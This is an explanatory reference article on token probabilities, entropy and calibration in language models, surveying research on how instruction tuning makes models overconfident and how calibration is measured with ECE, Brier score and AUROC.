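# Token probabilities in instruction-tuned language models: how training distorts them and what a top-k list reveals about entropy

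## What are token probabilities, calibration and entropy?

A large language model takes a passage of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chatbots and coding assistants write by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation.

Token probabilities can also help a reader or a piece of software decide which answers to check, if the probabilities match how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. For example, if a model is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidate tokens. Most people use models that a company has trained further to follow requests, and this training can change both calibration and entropy.

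### From logits to a token

Given the passage "The capital of Australia is", a language model first computes a long list of internal numbers. A final layer, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls the language modeling head, turns that list into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to any particular total. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but to keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only four (Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth), with logits of 3.00, 2.31, 1.61 and 1.61.

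The softmax function converts logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are about 20.1, 10.1, 5.0 and 5.0, which sum to 40.2, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than another's is always twice as likely.

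Whoever runs the model can adjust these probabilities by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, but neither changes the ranking of the candidates. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that a very high temperature gives all candidates almost the same probability, while a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the most likely one.

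The computer then picks a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the token. It writes "Canberra" if the number is below 0.5, "Sydney" if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and so on. A random number of 0.62 therefore produces "Sydney", which is wrong, even though the correct answer, "Canberra", had twice the probability. Software can avoid this by always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

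### Logprobs, surprisal and entropy

Programs usually store a probability as its natural logarithm, called the logprob. Canberra's logprob is ln 0.5 = −0.693 and Perth's is ln 0.125 = −2.079. Logarithms are convenient because they turn products into sums, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. Long answers get tiny probabilities even when they are good, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token, which is 0.71 for this answer.

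Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with 0.25 has 2 bits and one with 0.125 has 3. Dividing a natural-log logprob by −0.693 gives the surprisal.

Surprisal belongs to the token that came up. Entropy is its average over everything that might have come up, weighted by probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

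For the four cities this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. The minimum is 0, when one token has all the probability, and the maximum for four tokens is 2 bits, when each has a quarter. Temperature moves the entropy between those limits:

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.19 |
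| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.261 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 1.94 |

So an entropy figure means little without the temperature behind it.

### Calibration and how to score it

Nothing so far involves the truth about Australia. Calibration brings it in. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

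$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

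To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the model is overconfident and above it where the model is underconfident.

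Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers in all. Here are ten invented answers in two bins:

| Bin | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
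|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| above 0.5 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The lower bin holds four of the ten answers and the upper bin six, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.18.

That figure depends on the bins. With all ten answers in one bin, mean confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, so ECE drops to 0.10 because the four underconfident answers partly cancel the six overconfident ones. Published methods also differ. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width and score only the model's top choice. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and scores all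 four options of a multiple-choice question. Scoring all the options can lower ECE considerably. Suppose a model always puts 0.97 on its first choice and 0.01 on each of the others, and is right 70% of the time. If the correct answer is spread evenly over the other three options when the model is wrong, its ECE is 0.27 when only first choices are scored and 0.135 when all options are.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can also bring ECE to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. A model that gave 0.6 for each of the ten answers above would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score guards against this. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The ten answers score 0.253, and a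 constant 0.6 scores only slightly better, at 0.24. A constant 0.5 scores 0.25, so the invented model's confidence is almost useless. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score.

Miscalibration can be easy to repair. Guo and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single temperature on held-out data, which left every prediction unchanged. But their networks chose among fixed categories, and it is less clear what confidence refers to in open-ended text, which has no such list.

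### Token confidence, answer confidence and entropy

People use "confidence" for quantities that can vary independently. A token's probability is confidence about the wording at one position. If a model begins its reply to a geography question with "The" at a probability of 0.95, that number doesn't measure confidence in the geographical answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* when they used the first token's probability as a measure of certainty. They had to skip a list of tokens, including "The", "answer" and "is", to reach the first token of the answer itself.

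A model's confidence that an answer is correct has to include the probability of every way of wording it. Asked for the first president of the United States, a model might give 0.4 to "Washington", 0.3 to "George Washington" and 0.2 to some longer version, which adds up to 0.9 for the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues avoid this problem in multiple-choice tests by having the model reply with the letter of an option, so that each answer is a single token. For open questions, they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of "True", which they call P(True). A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that good calibration in token probabilities does not guarantee good calibration in stated confidence, or vice versa.

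Entropy depends on the whole distribution, including the tokens that were not sampled, so the top token's probability alone does not determine it. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 3.8 bits.

A model can give a wrong answer with low entropy. Simhi and colleagues collected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated trials, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as after a few lines written as a child with a school project. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had correctly named hydrogen chloride as the gas that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. In the child's setting, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. If one other token had the remaining 0.02, the entropy at that position would be 0.14 bits. Across their experiments,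 between 10% and 40% of such errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025), which examines the same kind of error, reports 9% to 43%.

These are shares of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, so they don't estimate the share among errors in general. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In one example from Simhi and colleagues, the model answered "species richness" to a question about the number of species in an area, and the dataset's answer was "biodiversity". Ecologists use "species richness" for exactly that count. The hydrochloric acid case is a clear error, and it is enough to show that a model can be wrong with low entropy. A model trained to decline unanswerable questions also produces "I don't know" with low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) lists this among the reasons why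 an entropy threshold cannot distinguish honest refusals from confident statements of fact.

High entropy can be just as misleading. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) note in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the replies "The capital of France is Paris." and "It's Paris." state the same fact but get different token-level scores. Suppose a model always answers Paris but is equally likely to open with "The", "It", "Paris" or "France". Its first-token entropy is 2 bits, higher than the 1.75 bits of the model above, which was unsure of its answer about Australia.

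As a remedy, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and computing the entropy over the groups (*Semantic Uncertainty*, 2023). If eight of ten samples say Paris in various wordings and two say Lyon, this semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, however varied the phrasing. The grouping is usually done by a second model that tests whether each answer implies the other, and it makes mistakes. Hoche and colleagues found that such models gave pairs of correct answers of very different length an average similarity of only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same. The method also can't detect an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the semantic entropy is then zero.

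### What the training stages are

A model's probabilities come from its training, which usually has several stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this next-token training on example answers to requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the second model with an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes this check as a rule that compares the output with a reference answer.

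"Instruction-tuned model" here means any base model trained further to follow requests. Lambert compares how a base model and an instruction-tuned model respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

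The first question for the rest of this reference is how such training changes token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions, and the tuned version had the higher ECE in all six, so the size and causes of this loss of calibration need explaining. The second question is how many of these probabilities an auditor, meaning anyone who tests a model from outside the company that runs it, can see. Calculating entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but commercial services return at most a short list of the most likely tokens with their probabilities, and for some models they return no probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the companies' reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

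## Why are pretrained models often well calibrated?

Pretraining scores a model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so a model has the lowest expected loss when its probabilities equal the true frequencies. This explains why base models are often calibrated on single tokens, but it isn't enough to explain calibration on whole answers. In long generated texts, even base models become miscalibrated in a different sense.

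### Why log loss favours true frequencies

Suppose a passage can continue in only two ways, and the first occurs with frequency $q$. If the model gives the first continuation a probability of $p$, its expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative while $p$ is below $q$ and positive once $p$ is above it, so the loss is smallest at $p = q$. Not every loss has this property. The table takes $q = 0.7$ and compares log loss with a simpler rule that charges one minus the probability of whatever happened:

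| Probability the model gives | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 1.389 |
| Expected loss under the simpler rule | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.340 | 0.304 |

Under the simpler rule, a model scores best by assigning probability 1 to the more likely outcome. Log loss penalizes this, because the loss on the 30% of cases that go the other way grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The same argument applies to a full vocabulary, where the expected loss is the entropy of the true frequencies plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match those frequencies.

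A model can be well calibrated without matching the true frequencies for every passage, which no model does. Suppose that when a model gives an event a probability of 0.9, the event happens only 70% of the time. Lowering all these predictions to 0.7 would cut the average loss in those cases from 0.765 to 0.611, without any new knowledge about individual passages. Training that keeps lowering the loss should eventually remove gaps like this.

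Training on log loss produces good calibration only if the loss also falls on text outside the training data. Image classifiers are often trained on log loss too, but the one that Guo and colleagues recalibrated had been badly miscalibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Classifier developers care about classification errors and often keep training after the log loss on test data has begun to rise, while language model developers watch that loss closely and stop before it does.

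The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found good calibration when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt, but worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature corrected most of this on several tests. Researchers also usually cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) as early evidence that base models can be well calibrated and that RLHF can harm their calibration.

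### From tokens to whole answers

A model can be well calibrated on individual tokens but badly miscalibrated on whole answers. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.8 at each of ten positions. On half of the questions, the top token is right at every position. On the other half, it is right 60% of the time, independently at each position. The top token is then right 80% of the time overall, so the token probabilities are calibrated. But the model gives the ten-token answer a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and that answer is right about 50% of the time.

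Different phrasings of the same answer add to the problem, because training never scores their total probability. It is therefore surprising that base models are calibrated on meanings at all.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. They start with a function $B$ that sorts every possible answer to a question into classes. Any sorting rule will do for the mathematics, but the useful one sorts by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The probability of class $k$ for question $x$ is the sum over all answers $z$ in that class:

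$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely class. If a model is semantically calibrated, the most likely class is right for 70% of the questions on which its semantic confidence is 0.7, and likewise at other confidence levels.

Now suppose it is right for only 60% of them. We could lower the loss on those questions by multiplying the probability of every answer in the top class by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. The multiplication takes the top class from 0.7 to 0.45 and leaves the other classes at a total of 0.3, so after rescaling the top class has 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. The average log loss falls by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top class if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a multiplier that depends only on the semantic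 confidence, can lower its loss.

The next step is to assume that a base model has already made every improvement of this sort that is easy for it to learn. This assumption is modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one, and earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of it. But nobody has proved it for real language models.

Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, so it has to build the adjustment into its next-token probabilities. If $c$ is the multiplier for the top class, the new probability of each candidate token is proportional to

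$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl[1 + (c-1)\,g\bigr]$$

where $g$ is the probability that an answer continuing with this token will end up in the top class. Take a question about the capital of France, with "Paris" as the top class at 0.7 and $c = 0.643$. After rescaling, an answer that opens with "Paris" becomes 14% less likely and one that opens with "Lyon" becomes a third more likely. If answers that open with "The" reach Paris 70% of the time, the probability of "The" doesn't change, and the adjustment comes later, when the sentence gets to the name of the city.

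So the network has to estimate $g$, which means predicting what its own answer will mean before writing it. It does not have to predict whether that answer is right. This leads to Nakkiran and colleagues' main conjecture, that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among the possible meanings.

Under this theory, base models that answer directly should be calibrated, whether they reply in a word or a sentence. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained on something other than log loss, such as human preferences, but doesn't rule it out. Calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought), because the model can't predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem before working through it.

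The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore make no prediction about calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. However, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration even on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labeled with letters.

### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They included five solved examples in each prompt and requested a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

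The semantic confidence for each question was the share of the most common meaning among 50 answers sampled at temperature 1. For the mathematics problems, simple text rules extracted the final answer from short or step-by-step replies. Another language model grouped the rest by meaning. The error measure was a smoothed version of ECE. The study included more than 650 evaluations, each on up to 10,000 questions.

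Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration depended little on how the answers were phrased or how accurate the model was. In contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the two teams measured different things.

Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. On OpenMathInstruct-2, calibration error for the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B ranged from 0.024 to 0.951, depending on the version and the style of answer. A model can reach an error of 0.951 only if it is almost certain of its answers and nearly all of them are marked wrong, so the answer format may partly explain the result. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when the prompt asked for a single word, and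 those replies were discarded.

Base and tuned models can differ in many ways, so comparing related models is more informative. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The base and SFT models, both trained on log loss, were better calibrated, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this result, but the comparison covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models.

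Step-by-step reasoning made models poorly calibrated on mathematics, and it made base models underconfident. If 30 of 50 samples reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the semantic confidence is only 0.6, even though the most common answer is right. This pattern occurred on almost every GSM8K question. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself didn't cause the underconfidence.

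To test the conjecture more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where the adapter predicted this well, the model was also well calibrated. The adapter did worst with step-by-step reasoning and with the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration was poor in those cases too. The result supports the conjecture, but it rests on 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one dataset. Some other property of reasoning could also make answers both hard to predict and miscalibrated.

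### Entropy drift in long texts

All of these tests end in an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. A story or an encyclopedia article has no such answer, so Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a different standard, which they take from work by Braverman and colleagues in 2020. A model $\hat p$ is entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\,[-\log \hat p(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\,[-\log \hat p(y)]$$

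where $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. The left side is the model's entropy, its average surprisal on text it has written itself. The right side is its log loss, the average surprisal on human text. Entropy is the loss the model would have if its probabilities were right, so comparing it with the actual loss is much like comparing confidence with accuracy.

The four-city distribution from the previous section had an entropy of 1.75 bits. If human writers always continue with "Canberra", which had a probability of 0.5, the log loss is 1 bit and the entropy is 0.75 bits too high. The standard compares averages, so a model can also meet it by being overconfident on some texts and underconfident on others.

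Base models start close to this standard and drift away from it as they generate text. During pretraining, the context is always human text, and the model predicts only the next token. During generation, the context fills up with the model's own output, including any odd tokens it sampled. An odd token makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another odd token more likely. Braverman and colleagues proved that a model with a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from human text can have an entropy at step $t$ that differs from its log loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. This is a worst case, but it shows that a small error at each step does not guarantee a small error later.

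Cao and colleagues measured the drift in 19 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems from 128 tokens of human text. There were 5,000 examples of each kind, and each sample had up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. On the models' own text, entropy per token kept rising. The samples with the highest entropy were gibberish, while those with very low entropy repeated themselves or copied training text.

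Larger models have a lower log loss, so they might drift less. Cao and colleagues estimated how much scale should help by analysing a toy model that derails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of derailing at each step scales as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens. With $\alpha = 1.5$, which they measured for code, ten times as much data cuts the chance by just over half. With $\alpha = 1.1$, close to the value for stories, it cuts the chance by only 19%, because more data keeps bringing in new rare tokens.

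The real models behaved similarly. For prose, the exponent relating calibration error to model size was about 0 in the older families (Llama 2 and Pythia) and −0.13 in the newer ones. For code, it was about −0.2 in the older families and −0.35 in the newer ones. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as much data, so larger models alone will not solve the problem for prose.

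The explanation is less certain than the measurements. It is based on three datasets, and the developers of every model family except Pythia have kept their training data private. The formula also assumes an infinite vocabulary, which is impossible when $\alpha$ is 1 or less, as it was for Wikipedia (0.92).

Entropy late in a long sample therefore reflects accumulated drift as well as uncertainty about the subject, even in a base model. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy but raises log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle avoid this trade-off by adjusting the probability of each candidate token for the entropy of the text likely to follow it. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss,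 and it left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much.

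## How much calibration is lost in instruction tuning?

On a standard multiple-choice test, six open models had an average ECE of 0.06 before instruction tuning and 0.22 afterwards, when prompted in the usual chat format. The increase ranged from 0.05 to 0.36 across models. Tuned models still usually give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, so the probabilities can help a user decide which answers to check.

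The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training (all training that follows pretraining) on part of MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects. It sorted the probabilities of all four letters, A to D, into bins and plotted them against accuracy. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training significantly reduced its calibration. The plots cover only one model at two points in its training, and they can't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt format, which usually changes at the same time.

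### Separating training from the chat format

Chat models receive each conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Base models normally get plain text. To find out whether the template itself causes miscalibration, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested their six models in three conditions: the base version with a plain prompt, the tuned version with the same prompt, and the tuned version with its chat template. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", and they recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The table shows ECE on MMLU, with accuracy in parentheses.

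| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 (62.8%) | 0.118 (68.8%) | 0.167 (69.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 (74.0%) | 0.080 (78.6%) | 0.109 (79.3%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 (67.7%) | 0.240 (69.8%) | 0.242 (73.0%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 (81.4%) | 0.113 (82.1%) | 0.137 (83.2%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 (49.5%) | 0.384 (57.0%) | 0.421 (58.1%) |
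| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 (73.0%) | 0.223 (74.4%) | 0.245 (74.5%) |
| Average | 0.062 (68.1%) | 0.193 (71.8%) | 0.220 (72.9%) |

Tuning alone raised the average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write these increases with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, not relative changes. The average ECE more than tripled. The split between tuning and template varies by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the template raised ECE almost as much as tuning did, while in Qwen3 4B it made almost no difference.

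Accuracy rose in all six models, so a drop in accuracy can't explain their loss of calibration. Gemma 3 4B gained almost nine points of accuracy but still ended up with the highest ECE, 0.42, which is about what a model would get if it were certain of every answer and wrong 42% of the time.

The Gemma result also seems inconsistent with the stated scoring method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues state that they calculate ECE over all four options. For a model that is certain of every answer, this gives half the ECE of scoring only the first choice. Such a model would have an ECE of only 0.21 if it were right 58% of the time, so the published figures look more like first-choice scores. The comparison between conditions still holds if the scoring was the same throughout, but it would be unwise to compare these figures with all-option scores from other studies.

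The sample also appears to be small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracy figures match a whole number of correct answers out of 285 (62.81% is 179 out of 285), which would mean five questions from each MMLU subject. With 285 questions, the standard error of an accuracy figure is almost 3 percentage points, so the template's average accuracy gain of 1.1 points could be noise. The largest increases in ECE are far too big to be noise.

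*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also reports this pattern in one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B. Its reliability diagrams show the base version as well calibrated on MMLU and the post-trained versions as significantly overconfident. Released chat models have usually gone through several stages of tuning, and some stages may not harm calibration. *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT improved confidence estimates, while reinforcement learning and DPO made models overconfident.

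### Reading confidence from letters or from full answers

All the figures above come from the probabilities of single letters. A researcher could instead measure the probability of each option's full text given the question. Oh and Hwang (2024) compared such measurement methods in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* and found no loss of calibration with some of them.

They tested base and tuned versions of open models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on five multiple-choice datasets. They measured confidence in three ways:

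- **Sum:** add up the scores of all the tokens in an option's text.
- **Minimum:** take only the lowest-scoring token in that text.
- **Letter:** list the options in the prompt and take the score of the option's letter.

The minimum is meant for options that share most of their wording. The four options in one MMLU question are masses that differ only in the exponent, such as 2.2 × 10¹¹ kg and 2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg, so most of each sum comes from tokens that all four share.

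With the sum method, ECE fell after tuning in some cases, such as Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. Oh and Hwang then used static calibration error (SCE), a variant of ECE that accounts for the probabilities of all the options, and found that it rose or barely changed in the same cases. With the minimum method, even SCE fell for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two tests of everyday reasoning, by 1% to 6%. With the letter method, SCE rose for every model on every task.

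Oh and Hwang call letters combined with SCE the stricter test and conclude that tuning harms calibration. There are good reasons to prefer this test, since letters avoid shared wording and SCE includes the lower-ranked options. But they chose to focus on SCE after seeing that it rose consistently, so the agreement is weaker evidence. A cautious reading is that tuning reliably harms calibration when models answer with a letter, and usually harms it when researchers score the full text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found their large increases using the letter format.

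The loss of calibration also seems to depend on the developer's training recipe. In the letter tests, OLMo 7B had the largest relative increase in SCE on every task and Qwen2 72B had the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this consistent order mainly to differences in tuning data and algorithms, because the models have similar architectures. However, they didn't test this by varying the data or algorithms, and the two models also differ greatly in size.

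### Calibration and ranking

A model's probabilities can be far too high and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

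Each of the table's three rows covers ten answers, six right and four wrong, grouped into the same two bins. The middle row uses the invented answers from the first section.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| The ten invented answers | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 for each right answer, 0.8 for each wrong one | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The bottom row has the worst calibration but is the most useful for finding errors, since a cutoff of 0.85 catches all four errors. It is based on an example in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), who tested 15 chat models, including GPT-4o, on five multiple-choice datasets with more than 640,000 prompts. For each question, they recorded the probability of the letter the model chose.

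Most of the models were overconfident. They often gave an answer a probability above 0.95 when only about 60% of such answers were right. More accurate models weren't better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07). The chat versions of Llama 3.1 had much lower calibration error than those of Llama 3, despite very similar accuracy. This again suggests that the training recipe affects calibration more than general ability does.

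Ranking did improve with accuracy. In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, Plaut and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. The weakest model, Falcon 7B, had an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to guessing, while GPT-4 Turbo had 0.86. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.60, even though both answered about 67% of the questions correctly.

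These results don't show how much ranking ability a model loses in tuning, because they don't include base models. Plaut and colleagues tried to test them, but many didn't answer consistently in the required format. Their conclusion that tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it relies on a comparison with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier results for other models.

Losing calibration has a practical cost even when the ranking is good. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and declining to answer scores 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering is worthwhile when

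$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 2$, a calibrated model should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.67. An overconfident model using this rule would accept answers with a stated probability of 0.95 but an accuracy of 60%, losing an average of 0.2 points on each. It needs a higher cutoff, chosen using questions with known answers. Plaut and colleagues found that 20 such questions were enough to improve scores substantially for both $c = 1$ and $c = 2$.

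Some papers use "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which makes results harder to compare. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), for example, measure what they call uncertainty calibration with AUROC in *Mapping from Meaning*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that AUROC wouldn't change if a model raised all its confidences by the same amount, so a high AUROC doesn't show that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

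### Confidence in the model's own answers

A researcher can ask the model whether an answer is right instead of reading the answer's probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this in three ways. They measured P(True), asked for a percentage, and asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

They suspected that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. To test this, they showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. They went through all four options for each question, so the model had to judge three wrong answers for every right one. These are the average ECEs for the six models on MMLU:

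| Condition | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
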